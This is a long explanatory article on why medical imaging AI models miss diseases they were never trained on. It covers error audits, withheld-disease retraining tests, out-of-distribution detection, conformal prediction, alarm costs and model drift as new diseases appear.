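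Developers can instead sort the test cases by recorded details, such as age, sex or type of scanner. This works whatever the network has learned, but it can't find a form of a disease that nobody recorded. For pathology software, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises marking the relevant subsets when building the test set. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that failures don't always follow the recorded details.

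Recorded details are also correlated with each other, so an apparent effect of age may come from a type of lesion that is more common in older patients. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* adjusted for breast density, race and age in mammograms and found that architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a false negative. Density and race had no significant effect on that risk, so a developer who compared results only by density and race would have missed the problem.

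### What IGUANA missed

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed audit of the errors made by IGUANA, a program that sorts microscope slides of bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal. IGUANA had an AUC of 0.98. Its developers intend it to report normal slides without a pathologist, so nobody would check a false normal.

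The test covered 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients at an English hospital trust. IGUANA classified 220 abnormal slides as normal, 10.4% of the abnormal ones, and 7.9% of the patients had at least one such error. Two pathologists then gave a precise diagnosis for each of the 218 slides they could still open.

The most serious miss was a rare form of adenocarcinoma, the usual type of bowel cancer. It was made up mostly of signet-ring cells, in which a large drop of mucus pushes the nucleus to one side. The test slides included adenocarcinomas, but this one belonged to a hidden subclass, and Evans and colleagues suggest that IGUANA missed it because it looked unusual. IGUANA also missed 11 benign polyps from another hidden subclass, a variety that lacks the saw-toothed outline it used to recognise such polyps.

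Other misses had different causes. IGUANA's model of the tissue is built around glands and does not cover granulomas (small clumps of immune cells) or spirochaetosis (a bacterial infection). On some slides it correctly marked a small abnormal area, but the rest of the slide was normal and outweighed that area in the final result. Review found that ten slides were normal or had only trivial changes. Another 90 showed ordinary active or chronic inflammation, which IGUANA should have been able to detect. Adding new diseases to the training data would not obviously fix these misses.

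The team also assessed how each error would have affected the patient. In 129 cases IGUANA had analysed every bowel biopsy from the examination, and in 114 of them (88.4%) the error would have done no harm, usually because IGUANA had flagged another biopsy from the same patient or because the missed polyp was low-risk and already removed. The other 15 errors, including the missed signet-ring cancer, would have led to some harm. The harm would have been major in one case, but the paper doesn't give the diagnosis.

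If each slide had been the patient's only one, 57.1% of the errors would have caused harm, though mostly minimal. Much of the protection therefore came from taking several biopsies, and a hospital that takes fewer would have less protection.

The audit counts the slides of each type that IGUANA missed, but not those it correctly flagged. The missed signet-ring cancer could have been the only one in the set or one of ten. To calculate IGUANA's sensitivity for each type, pathologists would also have to classify the slides it correctly flagged.

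### Withholding a disease and retraining

Neither a coverage table nor an audit can show what a model will do with a disease that has not yet appeared. The nearest substitute is to hide an existing disease from the model, as Shi and colleagues did with six chest diseases in *CheXseen*. A developer can turn that experiment into a routine test:

1. Choose a disease and remove every image that shows it from the training and tuning data.
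2. Retrain the model from the beginning with the same settings.
3. Set the operating threshold in the usual way, using only the remaining diseases.
4. Run the model on patients who have the withheld disease and nothing else, and on healthy patients.
5. Record the share of diseased patients reported as normal and the share of healthy patients flagged.
6. Put the disease back and repeat with the next one.

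Running the original model on the same patients shows how much of the error comes from the missing images. If the original model misses 5% of the patients with a disease and the retrained model misses 40%, the missing images account for the difference of 35 percentage points. The range across diseases is more useful than the average, because nobody knows whether the next new disease will resemble the easiest or the hardest of those tested.

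Retraining a model once for every disease takes a lot of computation, so a developer may withhold several diseases at a time. Dong and colleagues describe a team in the CXR-LT 2026 competition that split the 30 trained findings in three different ways, each time training on 24 and withholding 6. The team used the splits to tune its model, but the same design could measure false normals. However, if a developer withholds two similar diseases together, the model also loses whatever it could have learned about one from the other.

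Testing a model by withholding a disease from training overstates its safety if information about that disease remains in the training data. This can happen when a film shows two conditions but is labelled with only one. If a developer withholds tuberculosis by deleting every film with that label, some of the remaining films may be labelled only "pleural effusion", although tuberculosis caused the effusion and is also visible. The model can then learn to recognise tuberculosis as abnormal. To prevent this, the developer has to search the patients' reports and diagnosis codes as well as the labels.

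Co-occurring disease can also make the test misleading, because a model may flag a patient with tuberculosis and an effusion for the effusion alone. Step 4 therefore calls for patients with no other finding.

Leakage through pretraining is harder to control. Developers often adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. If that collection contained the withheld disease, the network has already been trained on it, even if the developers delete it from their own data. The risk is small for a network pretrained on everyday photographs, but one pretrained on hundreds of thousands of chest films and their reports may have learned what the disease looks like and what it is called.

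### Google's test on tuberculosis and COVID-19

Nabulsi and colleagues came close to this kind of test. They trained a network to give each chest film a single score for how likely it was to be abnormal. They pretrained it on everyday photographs. The main training set was 250,066 films from Indian hospitals, all taken before COVID-19 existed. The team removed every known case of tuberculosis from this set, though undiagnosed cases may have remained.

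The labelling made unlisted diseases easier to detect. A training film counted as normal only if its report matched one of the hospitals' standard texts for a normal study, and as abnormal if its report had no normal wording. A film showing a rare disease would therefore usually have counted as abnormal, whereas the labelling rule in CXR-LT 2026 gave such films a zero for every finding.

The team tested the network on two sets of films for each disease. The last three columns of the table use a threshold chosen for high sensitivity.

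| Test set | Films | Patients with the disease | AUC | Films flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, China | 462 | 241 | 0.95 | 56.9% | 90% | 80% |
| Tuberculosis, United States | 133 | 53 | 0.97 | 61.7% | 98% | 63% |
| COVID-19, first Chicago hospital | 1,819 | 583 | 0.68 | 94.0% | 97% | 8% |
| COVID-19, second Chicago hospital | 605 | 290 | 0.65 | 90.2% | 91% | 10% |

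The network did well on tuberculosis, which often looks like other lung infections that remained in the training data. For COVID-19, it flagged nearly every film, so its similar sensitivity is weak evidence that it can detect the disease. A program that flagged 94% of films at random would also catch about 94% of the patients with COVID-19. At a stricter threshold, chosen for high specificity, the network caught 23% and 17% of the COVID-19 patients, compared with 81% and 91% of those with tuberculosis.

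The low AUCs for COVID-19 do not prove that the network missed visible disease. The reference standard was a PCR test, which detects the virus, and many infected patients have a normal chest film. Many uninfected patients in these hospitals had other lung problems. At the first hospital, radiologists who saw only the films called 55% of infected patients' films abnormal and 25% of uninfected patients' films abnormal. A program that gave the same answers on every film would have an AUC of only 0.65, because the AUC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity (55%) and specificity (75%). At the second hospital, the figure would be about 0.61. By this rough comparison, the network did no worse than the radiologists.

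Counting false normals means counting the films that the network cleared but a radiologist would have called abnormal. The team's simulation of a shared workflow allows an estimate. In it, a radiologist read only the films the network flagged, and the rest counted as normal. Comparing the totals with those for radiologists who read every film suggests that, of the films the network cleared, a radiologist had called 2 of 109 abnormal at the first Chicago hospital, 1 of 59 at the second, and 13 of 199 in the Chinese tuberculosis set. About five of those 13 patients had tuberculosis.

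So the network hardly ever cleared a COVID-19 film that looked abnormal to a radiologist, but this was because it cleared very few films. The team had also set the threshold separately for each disease, using information that no hospital has when a new disease arrives. They chose it so that the network would catch 95% of cases in a separate set of 200 films, which included 95 with tuberculosis or 65 with COVID-19. A proper withheld-disease test would use the threshold set for ordinary patients, and the paper gives no results for either disease at that threshold.

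The paper does contain a small warning about unusual findings. On 810 films from ChestX-ray14, the network flagged 95% of the abnormal films, but 78% of the 58 in the "other" category, which again combined unlisted findings with films the radiologists disagreed about. It therefore reported about 13 patients with an abnormality as normal. These were difficult films, and two radiologists working from the images alone flagged only about half of them.

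### What CXR-LT 2026 measured

The CXR-LT 2026 competition tested more untrained findings than the Google study, but it measured a different ability. One task was to recognise the 30 findings with training labels, and the other was to recognise six without them: scoliosis (a curved spine), osteopenia (thin bones), goitre, enlarged lymph nodes, bullae (large air pockets in the lung) and infarction (tissue killed by a blocked vessel). Seventy-two teams registered, and 21 submitted final predictions.

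The organisers ranked the teams by mean average precision, which is the average precision for each finding, averaged over all the findings. To calculate it for goitre, one sorts the films from highest to lowest goitre score. At each film that really shows a goitre, one works out the share of films up to and including that one that show a goitre. The average precision is the mean of these shares. If only two films show a goitre and they come first and fourth, the shares are 1 of 1 and 2 of 4, so the average precision is 0.75.

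The best score was 0.585 on the 30 findings included in training and 0.432 on the six that were not. Dong and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that untrained findings are harder to recognise. They are probably right, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

Average precision depends on how common a finding is, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of films that show it. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also lists entries that did no better than chance, scoring about 0.06 on the trained findings and 0.17 on the untrained ones. The best entry therefore covered 56% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on the trained findings and 32% on the untrained ones, a larger drop than the raw scores suggest.

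The findings also differ in difficulty. The trained list includes pacemakers and other support devices, on which the winner scored 0.965. Among the untrained findings, the winner scored 0.878 on scoliosis, which appeared in 273 of the 384 test films, and 0.023 on infarction, which appeared in three. Those two findings each counted for a sixth of the mean. The winning team also used a different network for each task, so comparing its scores on trained and untrained findings is partly a comparison of two programs.

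It isn't clear that the six findings were unseen. The organisers supplied the same training films for both tasks and withheld only the labels, which would make the findings unlabelled rather than unseen, but the rules also banned supervised training on any image that showed them. For the untrained findings, the winner used a network that matches images with text, pretrained on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest films and reports. The rules allowed this as long as nobody had trained the network on labelled examples of the six findings. Radiologists commonly mention scoliosis in their reports, so the pretraining data quite possibly included both the word and images of the condition.

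The competition can't provide a false-normal rate. All 384 test films for the second task show at least one of the six findings, and "normal" is not a possible answer. Without healthy films, the test set also can't show whether a threshold is usable, because a program that flagged everyone would have no false normals and would look perfect.

Thresholds mattered a great deal in this competition. At a threshold of 0.5, the winner reported on average only 10% of the untrained findings that were present, while the runner-up, with a worse ranking, reported 49%. A hospital could learn little from either figure without also knowing the share of healthy patients flagged at that threshold.

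### What a small number of cases can show

Rare diseases leave few cases to test on, and a perfect result on a few cases is weak evidence. If a model misses a share *p* of patients with a disease, the chance that it misses none of *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 14% after no misses in 20 cases and 5% after no misses in 60. When there are no misses in more than about 20 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound. A single miss among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%.

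The Google model had a sensitivity of 100% for several findings in the Indian test set. The table shows that some of those results are compatible with a much lower true sensitivity.

| Finding | Cases | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| Acute fracture | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Lung mass | 29 | 0 | 10% |
| Interstitial lung disease | 45 | 0 | 6% |

The formula assumes that the cases are typical of the patients the model will be used on and that they are independent, so two films of the same patient don't count as two cases.

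Developers can use the frequency column of the coverage table to estimate how long it will take to collect enough cases. The Indian test set had 2 pneumothoraces in 7,747 films. At that rate, a developer would need about 230,000 films to find 60, although a rate based on two cases is very uncertain.

Collections with a higher share of rare findings are quicker to test on but may contain the wrong cases. The 810 films from ChestX-ray14 included 136 pneumothoraces, and the Google model flagged 99% of them. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a chest drain in about 80% of the pneumothoraces they examined from that collection. If the same share applies here, only about 27 of the 136 patients were still untreated. Even if the model flagged all 27, it could miss one in ten untreated patients, the group that most needs detection, because 27 cases are too few to rule that out.

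## Making the system flag what it does not recognise

A developer can estimate how often a model will miss an unfamiliar disease by withholding a disease and retraining, but this doesn't protect the patient who has one. To help that patient, the developer can add out-of-distribution detection, which scores how much each case differs from the training data. When the score is above a cut-off, the system abstains, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. The man with the broken rib would then get "unfamiliar film, needs a radiologist" instead of "no finding".

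Researchers usually report an AUC for these detectors too, with unfamiliar cases instead of diseased ones as the positives. Patients with listed diseases count as familiar, so a flag means that the case is unfamiliar, not that the patient is ill.

### Why a hand is easier to flag than a hairline fracture

An X-ray of a hand differs from a chest X-ray almost everywhere, and a new scanner changes the contrast and grain of the whole image. A novelty score based on the whole image will therefore rise sharply for the hand and noticeably for the new scanner, but hardly at all for a hairline fracture.

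A network that can tell biopsy slides from unrelated images may still fail to flag diseases it was not trained on. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell microscope slides of colon biopsies from everyday photographs, which it learned almost immediately. When they used the same network to pick out colon slides showing untrained diseases, its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

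Many published scores come from tests that are easier than recognising an untrained disease. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that most earlier work on unfamiliar images in dermatology dealt with poor-quality pictures or pictures of something other than skin. A test can also become easy by accident. If the familiar cases come from one hospital and the unfamiliar diseases from another, a detector can reach a high AUC by recognising the second hospital's scanner. A fair test takes both groups from the same hospitals, machines and years.

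### A threshold on confidence

In the easiest check, the system abstains if the classifier's highest softmax score is below a cut-off of, say, 60%. The developer needs some ordinary cases to choose the cut-off, but doesn't need to retrain the classifier or find unfamiliar images. This check would miss the broken rib in the softmax example, which scored 77% for "normal".

Guha Roy and colleagues at Google tested how well a classifier can flag skin conditions it has not seen before. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six ordinary photographs and a diagnosis pooled from several dermatologists. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as familiar and the other 199 as unfamiliar. They split the 199 between training, tuning and testing, so that no unfamiliar condition in the test set had appeared in training or tuning. The classifier's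 top score separated 937 test cases of unfamiliar conditions from 1,192 of familiar ones with an AUC of 0.721.

Dippel and colleagues cite a similar weakness in a program that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. It assigned 21.5% of slides showing other cancers to one of those two types with high confidence, although its developers had designed it to estimate its own uncertainty.

Models that score each finding separately have no single top score, so developers often use entropy to measure doubt about each finding:

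entropy of a score p = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, for a score of 50%, and falls towards 0 as the score approaches 0% or 100%. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026), a news report on a journal paper, describes a chest X-ray system that passes a finding to a radiologist when the entropy of its score is too high. When the system held back 30% of its answers, it reportedly made 25–36% fewer errors on the rest. But the four findings it looked for were all in its label set, so the gain comes from borderline cases of listed diseases. The man's scores of 5%, 8% and 3% have entropies of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.19, so by this measure the film with the broken rib is one of the clearer ones.

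### Distance from the training images

A detector can also compare a new image's features with those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance to class c = √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

Here f is the new image's list of features and μ_c is the average list for training images of class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The image's score is its distance to the nearest class.

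The matrix adjusts the distance for normal variation in the features. Suppose a model has two unrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 4. An image 4 units from the average on the first feature alone has a distance of 4, which is very unusual, while an image 4 units from the average on the second alone has a distance of 1, which is ordinary.

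This method needs many familiar images, though no unfamiliar ones. The Google team used 512 features, so one average and one matrix contain 512 + 512 × 512 = 262,656 numbers. Some of the common conditions had only about 80 training cases. The distance reached an AUC of 0.681, worse than the classifier's top score. Guha Roy and colleagues suspect that they had too few cases of some conditions to estimate the matrix reliably.

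Measuring an image's distance to the few most similar training images avoids that estimate. Dippel and colleagues tried this with features from several networks. As with the dogs and the cats, the result depended on what information the features retained. With a network pretrained on everyday photographs, the AUC for detecting uncommon diseases was 0.66 in the colon and 0.74 in the stomach. With CTransPath, a network pretrained on pathology slides, it was 0.90 and 0.95.

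Part of the improvement may come from data leakage, because the slides used to pretrain CTransPath covered 32 types of cancer, quite possibly including some of the stomach and colon cancers that the test treated as unfamiliar.

### A model of normal anatomy

Anomaly detection means learning what ordinary images look like and flagging departures from them. Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Faster and Better*, tested a simple version for CT scans of the head, built as follows:

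1. Align 191 normal scans to a template, so that each point in one scan corresponds to the same point in the others.
2. At each point, calculate the range of densities found in normal heads.
3. Align a new patient's scan to the template and mark every point outside the normal range.
4. Divide the marked volume by the volume of the brain to get a score between 0 and 1.

The tool labels a scan "normal" below a lower threshold, "pathological" above an upper one and "inconclusive" in between. The team had set both thresholds using 61 other scans from the same scanner.

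They then tested it on 80 scans, half of them abnormal. It labelled all 40 abnormal scans as pathological, 20 of the normal ones as normal and the other 20 as inconclusive. Finding no misses in 40 cases is still compatible with a miss rate of 7%, by the formula for small samples. The abnormal scans mostly showed tumours, strokes and bleeding, which are common and often large. Four of the eleven authors worked for the company deepc.

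The way the tool calculates its score suggests that it might miss small lesions. A 1-millilitre lesion takes up less than 0.1% of a 1,300-millilitre brain, so it barely changes the score. The tool might also miss lesions with the same density as healthy tissue, because they don't change the score at all.

This approach also requires normal images to be similar to one another. Dippel and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on normal biopsies. In theory, it should rebuild an unfamiliar disease badly, so the size of the error can serve as the score. Its AUC was only 0.66 in the colon and 0.64 in the stomach. The team points out that normal tissue varies much more than the factory parts on which such methods do well. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compares 23 methods, also warns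 that pathology images pose particular problems. A good result on head scans is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on biopsies.

### An "other disease" class

Developers can train an "other" class on rare diseases they have data for and hope that the system also assigns untrained diseases to it. The winners of the 2019 skin contest tried something similar, with little success.

The Google team had 1,111 training cases of 68 rare skin conditions, some with only one or two cases. The simplest version of the model put all 68 conditions in one class. A better version gave each condition its own class and added up the 68 scores. Suppose a patient has a condition outside the training data, and the model gives 40% to eczema and 2% to each of 30 rare conditions. Eczema is the top answer, but the rare conditions add up to 60%, so the system can flag the case.

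The team trained this version with a combined loss:

total loss = L_fine + λ × L_coarse

L_fine penalises giving the correct condition a low score. L_coarse penalises mistaking a common condition for a rare one, or the reverse. λ sets the weight of L_coarse, and 0.1 worked best of the values tried. At λ = 1, the detector's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.713, and the classifier's accuracy on common conditions fell from 74.0% to 50.5%.

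The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the share of one group that the detector gets wrong when the cut-off is set so that it gets 95% of the other group right.

| Method | Trained on rare conditions | AUC | Other group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | No | 0.721 | 81.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 90.4% |
| One "other" class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.3% |
| 68 rare classes, L_fine only | Yes | 0.783 | 72.9% |
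| 68 rare classes, combined loss | Yes | 0.794 | 65.9% |
| Five models with the combined loss, averaged | Yes | 0.830 | 61.4% |

Training on rare conditions clearly helped, but even the best detector would be hard to use at that cut-off. The AUC also rose with the number of different rare conditions used in training, from 0.731 with 17 to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with 68. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect more conditions to help further, though the last two increases added little.

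Dippel and colleagues trained their system without examples of rare diseases. In their biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 less common diseases made up the rest. For the stomach, and again for the colon, they trained a network to distinguish small patches of slides with common findings from patches of other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. A slide's score was the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches, so a small tumour could still raise it.

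The AUC for uncommon diseases was 0.950 in the stomach and 0.910 in the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, it was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon without retraining. Outliers worked best when they resembled the ordinary tissue. For the colon, using public slides of cancers in other organs as outliers gave an AUC of 0.83, while using slides of the small intestine alone gave 0.92. About 100 slides of common findings were enough for training, and ten times as many improved the results only slightly.

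These are the strongest results of any method here, but the test has weaknesses. Of the 100 uncommon colon slides, 23 showed adenocarcinoma, the most common bowel cancer, which any developer would put in the label set. Many of the other diseases had only one slide each. The team also took 74 of the 200 uncommon slides from archives going back to 2000, so the age of a slide may have helped the detector. Pen marks and blurred areas also raised the scores, though less than disease did.

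The detector did worst on faint changes. It missed intestinal spirochaetosis, an infection IGUANA also missed, and pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration. When the cut-off was low enough to catch every colon slide with an uncommon finding, the detector cleared only 4% of the slides with common findings. Excluding those two conditions raised this to 22%. For stomach slides, the figure was 36%.

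Dippel and colleagues conclude that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be diagnosed automatically with no risk of missing a rarer disease, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They apparently chose the cut-off using the same slides on which they tested it, which guarantees a sensitivity of 100%. Even if the system had flagged 100 out of 100 rarer cases on new slides, its true miss rate could still be 3%.

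### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lists every answer that the system can't rule out. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and sets aside a calibration set of cases with known diagnoses. Suppose a new prostate biopsy gets a cancer score of 30%, and only 0.8% of the cancers in the calibration set (8 of 1,000) scored that low. The system rules out cancer if the accepted error rate is 1%, but keeps it on the list if the rate is 0.1%.

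The system then does the same for "benign". If both answers remain, it flags the biopsy for a pathologist. If neither remains, the biopsy is usually very unlike the training data.

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested conformal prediction with an accepted error rate of 0.1%. On 794 ordinary biopsies, the classifier alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction, the system made one error but flagged 175 biopsies (22%). The calibration set contained only 366 cancers, so the system could rule out cancer only when a biopsy looked less like cancer than all of them.

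Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies of rare tissue types that appeared seldom or never in the classifier's training data, including benign growths that resemble cancer and unusual forms of prostate cancer. The classifier alone made 44 errors. With conformal prediction, the system made three errors and flagged 143 biopsies (80%). The reported error rate of 2% is calculated over all 179 biopsies. The system gave a single answer for only 36 of them, and three of those answers were wrong (one in 12), including a cancer reported as benign.

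This is good evidence that the method catches hidden subclasses, but it doesn't test the method on a disease outside the label set. All 179 biopsies were either benign or cancer, so one of the system's two answers was always correct. The system flagged them because it couldn't choose between those answers. It never ruled out both, which would have produced an empty list.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the list omits the true answer no more often than the accepted error rate, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. An unseen disease also breaks this guarantee, because a disease missing from the label set can never appear on the list. If patients with such diseases make up 0.5% of the total, the overall error rate is at least 0.5%, even if the developer set it at 0.1%. The system may still flag some of these patients, but if an unlisted infection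 scored 99% for "benign", the list would contain only "benign".

Olsson and colleagues could detect a change of scanner or laboratory by analysing as few as 10 to 49 slides together, but statistics over many patients don't show which patient needs a second look.

### Looking for a disease by its written name

In zero-shot classification, an image-text model can search for a disease that has no labelled training images. *OpenPath* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a set of phrases, each naming one possible class. The system measures how similar the image's list is to each phrase's list, and a softmax converts the similarities into scores.

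This again forces the system to choose among the listed answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4, a language model, to suggest other tissue types that might turn up. They wanted to choose useful images for experts to label, a task that tolerates more error than diagnosis. Of the bowel images the system picked, 78% belonged to the wanted types, compared with 34% of images picked at random. For skin images, the figures were 59% and 17%. Even with GPT-4's suggestions, the system picked many unwanted images.

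*Multi-Label Generalized Zero Shot Learning for the Classification of Disease* (Hayat, Lashen and Shamout, 2021) applied the idea to chest X-rays. Its network links images to disease descriptions drawn from medical texts, so it can score a disease without training images of it. It did better than two earlier methods but still needs a description of each disease.

With the broad image-text models of 2026, anyone can add a disease to the list by typing its name, without new images or retraining. But the model may find that disease less reliably than those it was trained on, as results for untrained diseases were weaker in both the liver study and the CXR-LT 2026 competition.

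Better models may improve those results, but someone still has to think of the disease and type its name. If a disease appears after the model's training, the model will not have learned its name. Doctors can describe the disease in older terms, such as "hazy patches at the edges of both lungs", but only after they have noticed it.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose a hospital searches every film for 100 diseases, and each search wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. If these errors are independent, the share of healthy patients with at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Lowering that share to about 10% would require each search to wrongly flag only one healthy patient in 1,000. So far, these models let a hospital search for more diseases, but they don't close the coverage gap.

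### What the flags cost

Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's patients have a disease that the model was not trained on, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, 50 have such a disease. The detector flags 45 of them and about 498 of the other 9,950, so only 45 of 543 flags, or about one in 12, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

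Real detectors can do much worse. At the cut-off that caught 95% of the uncommon diseases, the detector built by Dippel and colleagues wrongly flagged 27% of the stomach slides and 62% of the colon slides that had only common findings. The table applies those rates to 10,000 cases.

| Detector | Patients with an unfamiliar disease | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
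| Imaginary example | 50 | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Stomach | 50 | 48 | 2,693 | 2% |
| Colon | 50 | 48 | 6,149 | 1% |
| Stomach, unfamiliar diseases common | 1,000 | 950 | 2,436 | 28% |

The last row is closest to the Charité biopsies, in which the uncommon diseases made up about 10% of cases. The same detector is far more useful there because a larger share of the cases are ones it should flag.

Whether a hospital can handle 543 flags depends on whether a radiologist already reads every film. If so, a flag only prompts a closer look, but radiologists who find 11 out of 12 flags wrong may start to ignore them. If the model clears normal films without human review, each flag sends a film to a radiologist. Software set up for that use already sends radiologists the films of a third or more of healthy patients, so another 5% adds fairly little work.

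A hospital can measure a detector's false-flag rate before using it by running it on a few hundred recent cases. The hospital should repeat the measurement whenever it changes a scanner. It has to estimate the detector's sensitivity from tests on diseases withheld from training.

### Sorting unfamiliar cases into possible new diseases

Several of the 45 patients correctly flagged may have the same new disease. Category discovery is a way to find such groups. The system starts with labelled images of known diseases and a larger, unlabelled collection that may contain both known and new diseases. It sorts the unlabelled images into the known classes and some new groups, and a doctor then examines each new group to see whether it represents a disease.

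*MedXplore* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common design. Training makes the features of two altered copies of the same image more alike, does the same for images that share a label, and pushes the features of other images apart. The network also learns one reference point for each class and assigns each image to the nearest. One kind of error is to assign an image of a new class to an old one, as when an untrained disease is reported as normal. The paper reports that its additions to the design cut this error from 14.5% to 0.8% on a collection of endoscopy images.

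That result depends on He and colleagues' assumption that the total number of classes is known in advance. Researchers know the total because they create the "new" classes by hiding the labels of old ones. No hospital can know it, so one with 30 known diseases has to guess. If it asks for 31 groups and there are two new diseases, the system may merge them. If it asks for 35, the system may split a known disease into several groups and present some of them as new diseases.

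The standard design also favours groups of similar size, because part of its loss rewards spreading images evenly across the classes. But a new disease usually starts with very few patients. *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* criticises earlier methods for assuming balanced classes and proposes three harder tests: finding rare diseases among common ones, abnormal images when only normal ones have labels, and new subtypes within a known family of diseases.

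Even a well-separated group of images may not represent a disease. Images can form a group because they came from the same scanner or show the same type of implant, so the doctor who examines them needs to know where and when each was taken. The method also can't help the first patient with a new disease, because there are no similar cases to group with theirs.

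## How new diseases and new definitions make a deployed model incomplete

Developers usually freeze a model before release, so in its fourth year of use it still gives the same scores for the same image as on its first day. The patients change in the meantime. A short formula gives the effect on false normals:

false-normal rate at time t = sum over all diseases of [frequency at time t × (1 − sensitivity)]

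The frequency of a disease is the share of examinations in which the patient has it. Sensitivity here means the share of those patients for whom the model flags anything, since a patient flagged for the wrong disease is not reported as normal. The sum counts a patient with two diseases twice, so it is somewhat too high where diseases often occur together.

Suppose the diseases in the label set occur in 10% of examinations and the model flags 90% of those patients, leaving 10 false normals per 1,000 examinations. Then a new disease appears in 2% of examinations. It looks a little like one of the listed diseases, so the model flags 30% of the patients who have it and misses the other 70%, which adds 14 false normals per 1,000 examinations. The total rises from 10 to 24, and the share of sick patients whom the model flags falls from 90% to 80%. The model would still score 90% on the old validation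 set, because nobody in that set has the new disease.

A model's sensitivity can change even when the model is frozen. If a disease starts to appear in a milder form, the same model will miss a larger share of cases. Familiar diseases also become more or less common. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe how, when COVID-19 arrived, visits for other illnesses fell at a Canadian hospital group, so the mix of patients changed in two ways at once.

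A label set can go out of date in at least five ways. Some introduce a new appearance, some give an old appearance a new name, and some change only how often an appearance occurs.

| What changes | Example | Appearance | Name | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new pathogen | COVID-19, 2020 | Mostly familiar | New | From zero to very common |
| A new exposure | Vaping-related lung injury, 2019 | Mostly familiar | New | A short, sharp rise |
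| A known disease in new patients | Mpox, 2022 | Partly new | Changed during the outbreak | Up from almost zero in most countries |
| A complication of a new treatment | Brain swelling and bleeding under anti-amyloid drugs | Swelling unusual, bleeding familiar | Fairly new | Rises with the number of patients treated |
| A revised classification | Brain tumours, 2021 | Unchanged | New | Changes only on paper |

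Researchers have measured what existing models did with COVID-19 cases. The effects described below for the other four diseases are inferences from how those diseases look and how classifiers work.

### What older software did with COVID-19

The most useful test comes from *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, in which Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran version 2 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR. That version was designed to detect nodules or masses, infiltrates (patches where something other than air fills the lung) and pneumothorax, while a later version covered ten findings. The developers had trained version 2 on 54,221 normal and 35,613 abnormal films, including 6,903 that showed pneumonia, but the training did not specifically include COVID-19.

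The team collected X-rays of 80 infected patients from four Korean hospitals, taken between January and March 2020, and of 92 uninfected patients without pneumonia. Every patient also had a CT scan within 24 hours of the X-ray. At the usual threshold of 15%, the software flagged 57 of the 80 infected patients (71.3%). CT showed pneumonia in only 67 of the 80. The software flagged 54 of those 67 (80.6%) and missed 13.

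Five chest radiologists who read the same films without the software found 74.6% of the pneumonias on average, so the software found at least as many as they did. But it also flagged 45% of the patients without pneumonia, while the radiologists flagged about 33%.

The software missed 9 of the 29 patients with less extensive pneumonia on CT and 4 of the 38 with more extensive pneumonia. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059), but the same pattern was stronger among the radiologists and other doctors in the study. A model's sensitivity to a new disease therefore probably depends on how ill people are when they have an X-ray.

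One of the example films is a real case of a false normal counted as a correct answer. The patient had a fever and shortness of breath but tested negative for the virus and had no pneumonia, and the software gave the film a score of 13%, just below the threshold. A CT scan showed a blood clot in a lung artery, a dangerous condition that the team presumes caused the symptoms. A plain X-ray seldom shows such a clot, so better training might not have helped. Eight of the ten doctors wrongly suspected pneumonia on the film before seeing the software's result, and only three did after seeing it.

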